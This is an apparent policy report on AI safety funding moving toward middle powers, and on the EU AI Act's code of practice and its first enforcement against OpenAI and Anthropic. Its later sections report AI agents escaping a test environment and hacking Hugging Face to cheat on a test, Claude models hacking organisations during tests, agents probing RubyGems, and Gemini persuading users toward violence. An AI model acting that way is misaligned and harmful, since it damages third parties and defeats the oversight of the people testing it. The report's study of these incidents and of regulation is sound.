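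GovAI's choice of subjects may help explain why Washington still seemed worth the effort under Trump. Its researchers wrote about American jobs, exports of American AI, and whether data centres cost less to build in the United Arab Emirates than in the US. One project suggested how the Department of Labor could carry out a task from Trump's AI Action Plan. The administration wanted to know about these subjects, most of which are only loosely connected to catastrophic risk. GovAI also continued to work on Europe, proposing a British regulator for advanced AI and analysing part of the EU's AI Act. Garfinkel attributed the growth to decision-makers asking for more help and to government bodies usually being short of expertise, reasons that apply to every capital.

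The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, kept the support of Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* records that Open Philanthropy recommended a two-year grant of $11,510,081 in 2025, after an earlier grant in April 2024. The money is for general support, so the institute, which also studies international governance, could spend some of it on work with allies. Still, such a large commitment to an American think tank suggests that Open Philanthropy had not given up on American policy.

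Training programmes can serve several governments at once. In 2025, alumni of GovAI's programmes went on to the US Senate and AISI, among other places. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund has also paid for work in the US and Europe. In 2024 it gave $150,000 to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technical experts in the US government. In 2025 it made six grants, and Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* describes the policy groups among the recipients as working to shape frontier AI governance in the US and Europe.

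### Tests for the EU AI Office

Technical work moved towards allies more visibly than lobbying did. Founders Pledge made five grants in the first half of 2026, totalling almost $1.2 million. Of this, $700,000 went to evaluations for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The office was due to gain enforcement powers in August 2026. This legal authority, which the British and American institutes lack, attracted Founders Pledge to Brussels. It thought the office did not yet have the means to test frontier models well.

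Both evaluation grants concern manipulation, here meaning a model's tendency and ability to talk people into harmful beliefs. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, received $500,000. It had already found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though the model refused the same request when made directly. After FAR.AI disclosed the result, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance rate on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Apart Research received $200,000 for a six-month team to produce further measurements before the August deadline.

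FAR.AI's work writing tests for a European regulator comes close to redirection as defined above, although nothing suggests that the American non-profit gave up work for the US government to do it. The Gemini case complicates the argument for Brussels, because Google fixed its model after a private group showed it a fault, before the AI Office could compel anyone. Legal authority should matter more when a fix is expensive or the company disputes the finding. Relying on donated tests also carries some risk for a regulator, because developers release new models every few months and a grant for a six-month team will not cover many of them.

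The two remaining grants did not favour allied governments in particular. The EvalEval Coalition received $63,000 for a public dashboard based on its common format for test results, which the US testing centre, CAISI, has adopted. Future Matters, a non-profit in Berlin, received $301,600 to run coordination groups for about 130 organisations in the US and elsewhere. Founders Pledge thought these groups were necessary because dozens of organisations had responded separately to Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos, duplicating work and contradicting one another in public.

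Other groups bring scientists, officials and advocates together. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, drew more than 250 people to a conference in October 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings of leading scientists from around the world. The drop comes from one foundation and may not reflect a wider trend.

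### What the largest funders did

The sums so far are small next to the field's total budget. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from the summer of 2026, estimates what the main funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and what they would give in 2026. Many of the numbers are guesses from public information, and some money may appear twice when one funder gives through another. These are the five largest:

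| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |

None of these totals is broken down by the government that a grant aims to influence, so nobody can say whether the share aimed at allied governments rose or fell. The amount aimed at them could easily have risen while the share fell.

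Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, matters most because of its size. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, published in March 2026, reports that its spending on technical safety research more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving attributed the increase to better AI models, which had made safety experiments more practical and left money and talent as the main constraints. This research can help any government that tests models, wherever the researchers work, so the increase is not evidence for or against a shift to allied countries.

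The letter describes a "diversified approach" to policy, with no single theory of how to make AI go well. Coefficient Giving was open to work with allies but did not single it out. Its call for AI governance proposals, which closed in January 2026, offered grants, typically of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. *Request for Proposals*, a listing of that call, includes international coordination among the eligible subjects, with law, policy and technical governance. Applicants could come from any country, though grants to charities outside the US might need extra checks. Coefficient ruled out governance work that was unlikely to have major relevance to global catastrophic risks. In summer 2026 it was hiring staff in Washington to work on US AI policy.

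There is also reason to doubt the table. According to the letter, Coefficient's AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because some of its teams would spend the year helping to start new organisations that could absorb more money later. The digest's estimate of $1 billion could therefore be much too high.

Some philanthropic money for AI policy in Europe goes to issues other than frontier models. The European AI & Society Fund pools money from a group of foundations and has awarded €13.6 million since 2020, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. It supports public interest groups that work on AI in areas such as healthcare, migration and consumer rights. In 2025 it distributed €2.4 million and received a record 325 proposals, according to its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026). These grants should not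 be counted as redirected safety money, because the fund had already been working on other problems for years. Similarly, Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* of September 2026, which offers $10 million for community-led work on AI in the US, is not evidence that safety funders returned there, because it covers education, labour and culture.

### The Astralis and Macroscopic call for proposals

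In the autumn of 2026 two funders asked for proposals specifically on middle powers, the best evidence that funding had begun to go to this work. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered around $10 million, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million, and a deadline of 23 October. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit that also funds work on AI misuse and on cooperation between advanced AI systems, collaborated on the call.

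The funders had no fixed list of countries. Their examples were five European states (Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands), Canada, and four countries in Asia and the Pacific: Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Blocs such as the EU also counted. They invited researchers and writers, but also people who build things or bring others together, to apply under five headings:

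- recognising what is at stake for middle powers;
- building leverage;
- using that leverage to make AI safer;
- helping the great powers to coordinate;
- bringing more people into the field.

Their argument starts from the forecast that companies will build AI that can automate AI research within a decade, and perhaps much sooner. Each generation of models could then design the next one faster, and progress that would have taken centuries might take a few years. They fear new biological and cyber weapons, a small group using AI to seize power, and AI systems that escape human control. They think the first systems that can automate AI research will almost certainly come from the US or China.

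The funders believe middle powers could still affect the outcome because they make essential parts of the chip and robotics supply chains and have large markets, capital and skilled officials. These countries could also evaluate models independently or serve as neutral monitors of an agreement between the US and China. The funders cite as evidence the EU's binding rules, Britain's creation of the first AI safety institute, and a research agenda that Singapore drew up with American and Chinese scientists. All three began before the American retreat or within a few months of it, so they are better evidence of what allies could do when Washington was cooperative or indifferent than of what they can do when it opposes them.

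The funders also appeal to countries' self-interest. If AI does most intellectual work, they argue, a country without reliable access to the best models will struggle to keep a relevant economy, a working security service or its sovereignty. A government can accept this argument and conclude that it needs more data centres, without considering how to make models safer. The funders' advisers include Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who led the International AI Safety Report, and Leicht, who had urged safety groups to stop trying to steer American developers from abroad. The call still has a heading for that kind of leverage, so the funders seem willing to fund both approaches.

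Ten million dollars is a large sum for a young subject but small relative to the field's total funding. It is less than the single grant to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It is also under 1 per cent of the digest's forecast for giving by AI safety funders in 2026, and would be even if Coefficient gave no more than in 2025. The call equals roughly a tenth of Macroscopic's planned giving for the year, although the funders have not said how they are splitting the cost.

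The call is harder to attribute to Vance, because it came some twenty months after his Paris speech but only a few months after Washington had cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Foreign policy institutes took up the subject around the same time. In September, Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argued that middle powers could preserve some technological choice between the US and China if they acted together. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued for British leadership, and Winter-Levy (2026) and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment set out four scenarios in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*. Brookings and Carnegie are Washington institutions, and all three publications are at least as much about dependence on foreign technology as about safety. This sequence suggests, but doesn't prove, that fear of losing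 access to American models attracted more new money and authors than disappointment over American safety policy did.

Astralis expected to make final decisions within eight weeks of an application, which means mid-December 2026 for the last applicants. Until the recipients start work, the call is evidence of what two funders want, but it doesn't show that any organisation has redirected its work.

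## What the EU code of practice requires and who shaped it

Founders Pledge paid for tests for the EU's AI Office because the office could rely on a law. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes duties on any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that, of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The Act states its duties in a few lines, and a much longer code of practice sets out how to meet them. Developers may decline to sign the code, but they must still comply with the Act.

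### What the AI Act requires

The rules are in Articles 51 to 55. Article 53 applies to nearly every general-purpose model, with some exemptions for open-source ones. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a developer to keep technical documentation for regulators, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint a representative there before releasing a model.

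The most capable models face further duties. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model counts as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if it is among the most advanced, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold. Companies plan their computing use in advance, so the notice can be due before training has finished.

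The EU AI Act's *Article 55* sets four duties for these models. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

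These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

Whether the law covers internal deployment is less clear. The Act excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as being on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. An unreleased model that writes the software behind a company's European products might fit that description. One that only helps with research probably would not, although it could speed up the development of the next model. The Commission's reading does not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act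 authoritatively.

### Calculating whether a model crosses the threshold

Developers can estimate training computation from the size of the model and the amount of data. A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token: two to run the token through the model and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, the sum is:

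6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This is 3.6 times the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same data would need 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. With that much data, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow any estimation method accurate to within 30 per cent, and an error of that size would not move either example across the threshold.

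The guidelines also specify which computation to count. Developers must include fine-tuning and the computation they use to generate private training data, even data they later discard. They can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model in distillation.

The distillation rule leaves a sizeable gap. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates one trillion tokens of private training data, which takes 8 × 10^23 operations. The developer then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens, including those, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24. The total for the small model is 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the threshold, but the small model may have gained some of the abilities of a model well above the threshold.

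The threshold also doesn't count the computation a model uses to answer questions, though a model with more time to reason can often do more. Another problem is that better training methods let developers reach the same level of ability with fewer operations each year. The Commission calls training computation an "imperfect proxy" and has the power to change the threshold. It can also designate a dangerous model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, but this depends on someone noticing the model.

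Wrongly including a model is easier to fix than missing one. If a model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations but is well behind the frontier, its developer can ask the Commission to exempt it. The developer must supply the evidence and keep meeting its duties while the Commission decides. It cannot use its safeguards as grounds for exemption, because the Commission considers that a model still poses the risks its safeguards are meant to control.

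### What signing the code changes

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters help developers comply with Article 53. The safety and security chapter is for the few companies with systemic-risk models and sets out how they can comply with Article 55.

Signing the code makes it simpler to show compliance. The Commission mainly checks whether a signatory keeps to the code, and may count the signatory's efforts in its favour if it later sets a fine. A company that refuses to sign must show compliance in some other way. The Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information.

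The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, so signatories can still be found in breach. The code is a stopgap until Europe's standards bodies produce formal standards. A company that meets those standards will be legally presumed to comply, which is stronger protection than the code offers.

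### From a safety framework to a decision on release

A signatory to the Safety and Security chapter begins by writing a safety framework. Sixteen companies made a similar promise in Seoul, but signatories must now send the framework to a regulator. The company divides each risk into tiers, defined by measurable levels of capability, and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must also estimate when its models will reach the next tier and explain whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions. The framework must be ready within four weeks of the company notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework internally, and then review the framework at least once a year.

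Every signatory has to examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The list is broader than the voluntary American testing scheme of June 2026, which covers only cyber capabilities. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to privacy, democracy and public mental health, but each company decides which of these its model poses.

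The company then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. It gathers evidence from outside the model, such as records of past incidents, works out how the harm might come about, and tests the model. Testers must put at least as much effort into bringing out dangerous abilities as a real attacker would, and must guard against sandbagging, in which a model performs badly on purpose when tested. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is a substantial delay for companies that release models every few months.

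A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for poor tests and failed safeguards. Otherwise it must improve the safeguards, reassess the model and, where necessary, restrict, withhold or recall it. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch non-profit ALLAI, likewise describes this as a decision about development and use as well as sale.

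As with the Seoul commitments, the company sets the standard and judges whether it has met it. But under the code, it must justify both the standard and its judgment to the AI Office, which can disagree. The code does not guarantee that the AI Office has the staff and political backing to do so.

### Reports, outside evaluators and security

The company gives the AI Office a model report containing a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that argument would fail, and all the test results needed to understand the risks. The report also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see some of the raw evidence. The company must also describe how it plans to develop the model over the following six months. It normally has to update the report every six months for its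 most capable models, and it must complete an update before releasing any change that would undermine its earlier argument.

The company must deliver this report to the AI Office by the day of release, but the office does not have to approve it before the model goes on sale. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a short interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. Officials may therefore be reading about a model's dangers after customers have started using it. The code commits a company to stop its own release, but it gives the regulator no waiting period in which to block one.

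Companies may redact the report only where national security laws require it. This exception could matter for American developers, because the US government now measures their models' cyber abilities in a classified process. A developer might have government findings about its own model that it could not legally share with the EU.

Before release, signatories must also bring in outside evaluators who do not depend on them financially. A company can skip this step if the model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. It can also skip it if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, finds nobody qualified, but it must then treat its own results as less certain. The second exception was probably unavoidable, given that the Commission described outside evaluation as "still developing", but it makes the safeguard weakest for unusual risks that few people know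 how to test.

After release, the company has to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with minimal safeguards. It may not sue or otherwise punish evaluators who follow basic rules on confidentiality and safety for publishing what they find. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

The security commitments deal mainly with theft of the model. At a minimum, a company must be able to resist insiders and a criminal group of about ten skilled professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must consider stronger attackers, such as foreign intelligence services, if it expects them. The measures include encrypting the model, checking the backgrounds of staff with access to it, and running it in isolated environments so that it cannot copy itself elsewhere. A company is exempt if anyone can already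 download a more capable model.

When something goes wrong, the deadline for an initial report depends on the harm:

| Harm in which the model played a part | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

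The reporting period begins when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The company must then send further information at least every four weeks until it has resolved the problem, and a final report within 60 days after that. A near miss does not require its own report.

Most of this information stays with the regulator. Companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. This makes it harder for Americans to benefit from European disclosure, since an American official or researcher would see the summary but not the evidence behind it.

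### Who wrote the code

Safety researchers shaped the code much more directly than they could have by lobbying, because the European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the three working groups behind the safety chapter. One of the six vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung, worked at GovAI. In a statement published with the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, those in charge of the chapter recalled that they had started nine months earlier. That was in the autumn of 2024, before Trump won the presidential election, so their influence on European rules did not result from the American retreat.

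The drafts went through several rounds of comment. Participants had until 15 January 2025 to respond to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which combined broad commitments with specific measures and key performance indicators. The chairs admitted that they had focused on refining these elements rather than making them fit together. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) followed in March, a month after the Paris summit. In *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Andrews reported for the privacy association IAPP that negotiations lasted until 10 July, when the Commission published the final text, three weeks before the legal duties began.

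The chairs took comments on the third draft through a survey, working groups and separate workshops held only for model providers. These companies have technical knowledge that drafters need, such as how long an evaluation takes. But the workshops also let companies the rules would cover argue their case without their critics present, which is a reasonable ground for complaint regardless of what they said.

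Much of the argument took place in surveys and meetings, so it is hard to credit a particular clause to a particular group. The final chapter omits the performance indicators and relies more on terms such as "appropriate" and "state of the art", which give companies more freedom and leave the AI Office to argue over what they mean. Developers also got the right to set their own risk tiers, a report that needs no approval, and limited publication. Safety advocates got outside evaluation, protection for researchers who publish criticism, and loss of control as a compulsory subject. Groups concerned with discrimination or privacy got less, because companies only have to consider whether those risks apply.

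Researchers also tried to assess how much the measures would change what companies do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft with what leading companies had already promised or were already doing. Siméon Campos of SaferAI, who had urged Europe to lead after Paris, contributed to the paper. Such a comparison can help both supporters and critics of the measures, since a measure that some companies already follow is easier to defend but achieves less. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre in Washington, called the final chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and thought it might point to the norms that will shape expectations worldwide.

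Safety organisations then turned to helping companies comply. In August 2025 METR (2025), an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, released a template for a safety framework based mainly on the code, and put it in the public domain so that any developer could copy it. It had already prepared a version based on the code's third draft, and by November it had revised the template to link individual clauses to measures in the code. This technical work was modest, and METR could do it for a European regime without leaving the US.

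### Who signed

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to take part, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories:

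- **American:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER.
- **Others:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo and Pleias.

The list had shrunk because some small firms dropped off it. Accexible, for example, appeared on an earlier European Commission version. This matters little for frontier safety, since few of the smaller companies train models large enough for the safety chapter to apply.

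Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer has signed. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act if they offer a general-purpose model in the EU, but they have to prove their compliance in other ways.

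A developer can refuse to sign the code and still have a safety plan. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with the code's measures. It lists published frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. OpenAI, a signatory, explained how its practices matched the code in July 2026, just before enforcement began, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026).

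### How much the code adds to California's SB 53

California has its own law on frontier models, known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Leicht called the EU's safety chapter a "very effective implementation tool", but doubted that the transparency it brought was enough of an improvement on SB 53 to justify the effort. The two regimes compare as follows:

| Subject | EU Act and code | California's SB 53 |
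|---|---|---|
| Models | Presumption above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Companies | Any that puts such a model on the EU market | Main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety framework | Full text to the AI Office, public summary where necessary | Company publishes it, with some redactions |
| Report at release | Full report to the AI Office, public summary where necessary | Company publishes a report with summaries of its risk assessments |
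| Outside evaluation | Compulsory for signatories, with exceptions | Company states how far it used outside evaluators |
| Decision to release | Only if the company finds the risks acceptable | No general rule, but the company must follow its own framework |
| Security | Minimum level of protection against theft | Company describes its own measures |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
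| Internal use | Company describes it in the model report | Company regularly sends the state a summary of its risk assessments |

Leicht has a good case on public transparency. California's SB 53 lets the public read a company's framework with some redactions, while the code may give them only a summary. SB 53 also deals more directly with models that a company uses internally, and its duties are compulsory even for companies that dislike them, such as Meta.

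His doubt is less convincing for the rest of the table. California does not require an outside evaluation, set a minimum level of security or give officials the full evidence behind a release. The EU also covers many more models. The 400-billion-parameter example is well above the European threshold but reaches barely a third of the computation threshold in SB 53. A model trained on the same data would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to come under the Californian law.

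The laws also differ over which harms count. Schwab and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Gomez and others, who found that SB 53's "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct European equivalents, so a company may have to report an incident to one government but not the other. Gomez and others also found gaps in reporting, including no duty to report near misses or to add up related incidents that are individually too small to count.

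The objection about effort is weaker because the drafters could not have known that California would cover some of the same ground. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024, when the European drafting was about to begin, and signed SB 53 a year later, after the code was complete.

For Americans, the value of the additional European requirements depends on whether companies apply them outside Europe. Companies sometimes adopt EU rules worldwide because a single global product is cheaper, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. Christoph (2026), whose argument Schwab and colleagues review, suggests that AI rules may not produce much of this effect because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only Europeans the extra paperwork. Iradukunda (2025) argues, however, that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so a separate European version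 would be costly to maintain.

Each argument applies to a different part of the code. Stronger protection against theft benefits everyone if the company has only one model to steal. Everyone also benefits when an outside evaluator finds a fault before release, provided the company fixes it in the version it sells worldwide. But the model report can stay in Brussels, where American officials have no right to see it.

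## Whether the EU can enforce its rules on American developers

A developer's report to the EU is of little use unless officials can check it and act on what they find. They need legal authority over the company and its conduct, enough expert staff to test its claims, and politicians willing to risk a dispute with the US government. By early December 2026 the EU had strong powers over models on sale in Europe, but its powers over models still inside a laboratory were doubtful. It had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that broke into other organisations' computers, but had taken no further action against either company.

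### The powers in force since August 2026

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which its AI Office exercises, took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) points out that these powers, like the Act's duties, extend to companies based abroad. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers, each more intrusive than the last.

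- **Information (Article 91).** Officials can demand technical documents, summaries of training data and model reports. A company that fails to answer, or gives incomplete or misleading answers, risks a fine.
- **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the documents are not enough, the office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. A warning from the Commission's scientific panel can also set off an evaluation.
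- **Corrective measures (Article 93).** The office can require a company to meet its duties or reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company before it evaluates a model or orders a measure. If the company offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. EU competition officials often settle cases this way. Settling is faster than going to court, but the result depends on how precise the commitments are.

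Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is:

0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because for larger companies 3 per cent of turnover is more than €15 million. Christoph notes that the EU's laws on online platforms and personal data allow higher fines, of up to 6 and 4 per cent respectively.

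A fine of three per cent of a year's turnover equals about eleven days of sales. The code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so a company racing a competitor might risk a fine years later rather than accept a delay now. An order to leave the European market would usually be a bigger threat, but it would apply only within the EU.

### The first four months of enforcement

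The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in the EU, had found the office "very cooperative" until then.

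Much of this first round concerned copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the safety questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know:

- how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
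- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Virkkunen would not name the companies that received these questions. She said some developers were not sent any because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which companies have had to answer in writing. A company that ignores a first request is not fined immediately. Euractiv explains that the Commission can send a second request, and that the company risks a penalty if it ignores that one too.

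The office also opened three channels for information that companies might not volunteer. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a complaint tool open to any person or company, a channel for businesses that build on someone else's model, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers who work with AI developers. The whistleblower tool could be the most useful for learning about internal deployment, since a company's own staff are often the only people who know how it uses an unreleased model.

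In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems that had escaped control, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Officials had found the documents the companies supplied voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By late November they wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. They also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

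On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had therefore used the first of its three powers, requesting information, against both companies, but had not announced using the other two.

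Four months is not slow for the Commission. The EU's duties for the largest online platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X, Elon Musk's social network, within months. But Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, and X received its first fine, of €120 million, only in December 2025. An AI case at that pace would end long after customers had moved to newer models. In June the US Commerce Department got Fable 5 taken off the market the day it sent its letter, though its legal basis was much weaker than the Commission's.

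### What the EU knew about the Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Tech Policy Press called the OpenAI case an example of the type of systemic risk the AI Act was designed to address, since it combined a loss of control with a cyberattack. The incident happened less than two weeks before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

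The EU depended on the companies to tell it about the incidents, and accounts conflict on whether it knew before the public did. On 31 July, officials told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission privately before the incidents became public, according to Foo (2026). Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from "a company blog post", 高 reports. The officials were better placed to know, but did not say whether the companies had told them days or hours ahead.

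OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face hack but not of two other incidents. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. In the other, in May, they targeted RubyGems, an online software library. Independent security researchers revealed the RubyGems incident in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the library for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempted exploit. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company had sent no formal report on RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

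It is unclear whether OpenAI broke the law by staying silent. The Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", but how serious an incident has to be is open to argument. The code does not require a separate report on a near miss, which could include a failed attempt to exploit a flaw. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. This is a serious weakness in a law meant to catch loss of control early, because an agent's failed attempts are the best warning that a later one may succeed.

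### Whether the rules reach tests inside a laboratory

The companies' best defence is that the models were still being tested. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether it covered the hack, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) also questioned whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

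Both positions have support in the Act. The research exemption favours the companies, but once a systemic-risk model is on the European market, its developer must assess and reduce risks from its development as well as its sale and use. Much therefore depends on whether the model was on the European market at the time of the test. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe, it would struggle to argue that the exemption covered that model. The Commission would have a weaker case over a prototype that no customer had used.

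The EU would have its weakest case over a model that only helps researchers design its successor, because the Commission's guidance on internal use probably doesn't cover such a model, even one that runs for months with internet access. The EU can ask about the model when it examines a related product, and a developer that wants good relations may answer. But that is weaker than the power Congress could give a US regulator to enter the building and inspect the model.

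A formal investigation would at least force the Commission to commit to an interpretation of the exemption. A company that lost could appeal to the EU's courts, and their ruling would bind the Commission in later cases. That would bring some certainty, but probably years after the hack.

### A safety unit of about 40 people

Stan reports that the EU unit that evaluates the most capable models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, and the New York Times put the number at about 40 two months later. AISI, its British counterpart, had more than 100 technical staff by 2025 but no legal powers.

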